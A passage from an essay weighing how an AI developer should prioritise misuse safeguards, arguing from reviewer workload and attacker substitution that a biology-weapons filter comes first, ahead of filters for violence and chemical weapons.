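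The conflict over staff time is more serious. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology filter's rules, consulting experts and retraining the filter. The virologists could not easily have switched to work on explosives, but the engineers and the people who review suspicious accounts could have. Suppose the reviewers can read 1,000 reports a day, and that the biology filter produces 100 and a new filter for violence produces 3,000. If they pick reports at random, they will read only about a third of the biology reports, whereas before they read them all. If they always read the biology reports first, they can still read 900 about violence, or 30% instead of about 32%, because there are so few biology reports.

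Attackers who are refused help may switch to another weapon or another source of help, which slightly favours starting with the severe attacks. Someone who can't get help with a biological weapon may turn to a bomb, as some of Binder's plotters did, and that will usually kill far fewer people than a successful epidemic. A bomber who is refused help can try a search engine or another chatbot, so a single company's refusal may prevent little. But Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, a safeguard on that model prevents more of the harm it targets, at least until competitors' models offer the same abilities.

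A leading developer that could build only one specific safeguard should therefore probably start with biology. Hersman and Nelson ask what to add after that, and they don't estimate how much work their additions would take. Millett and Snyder-Beattie don't want all resources to go to extreme risks either, partly because many measures reduce both extreme and lesser risks. Once a biology filter works well, another month spent refining it may achieve less than a month of proper tests for chemical weapons, where three experts could not agree whether the model helped at all.
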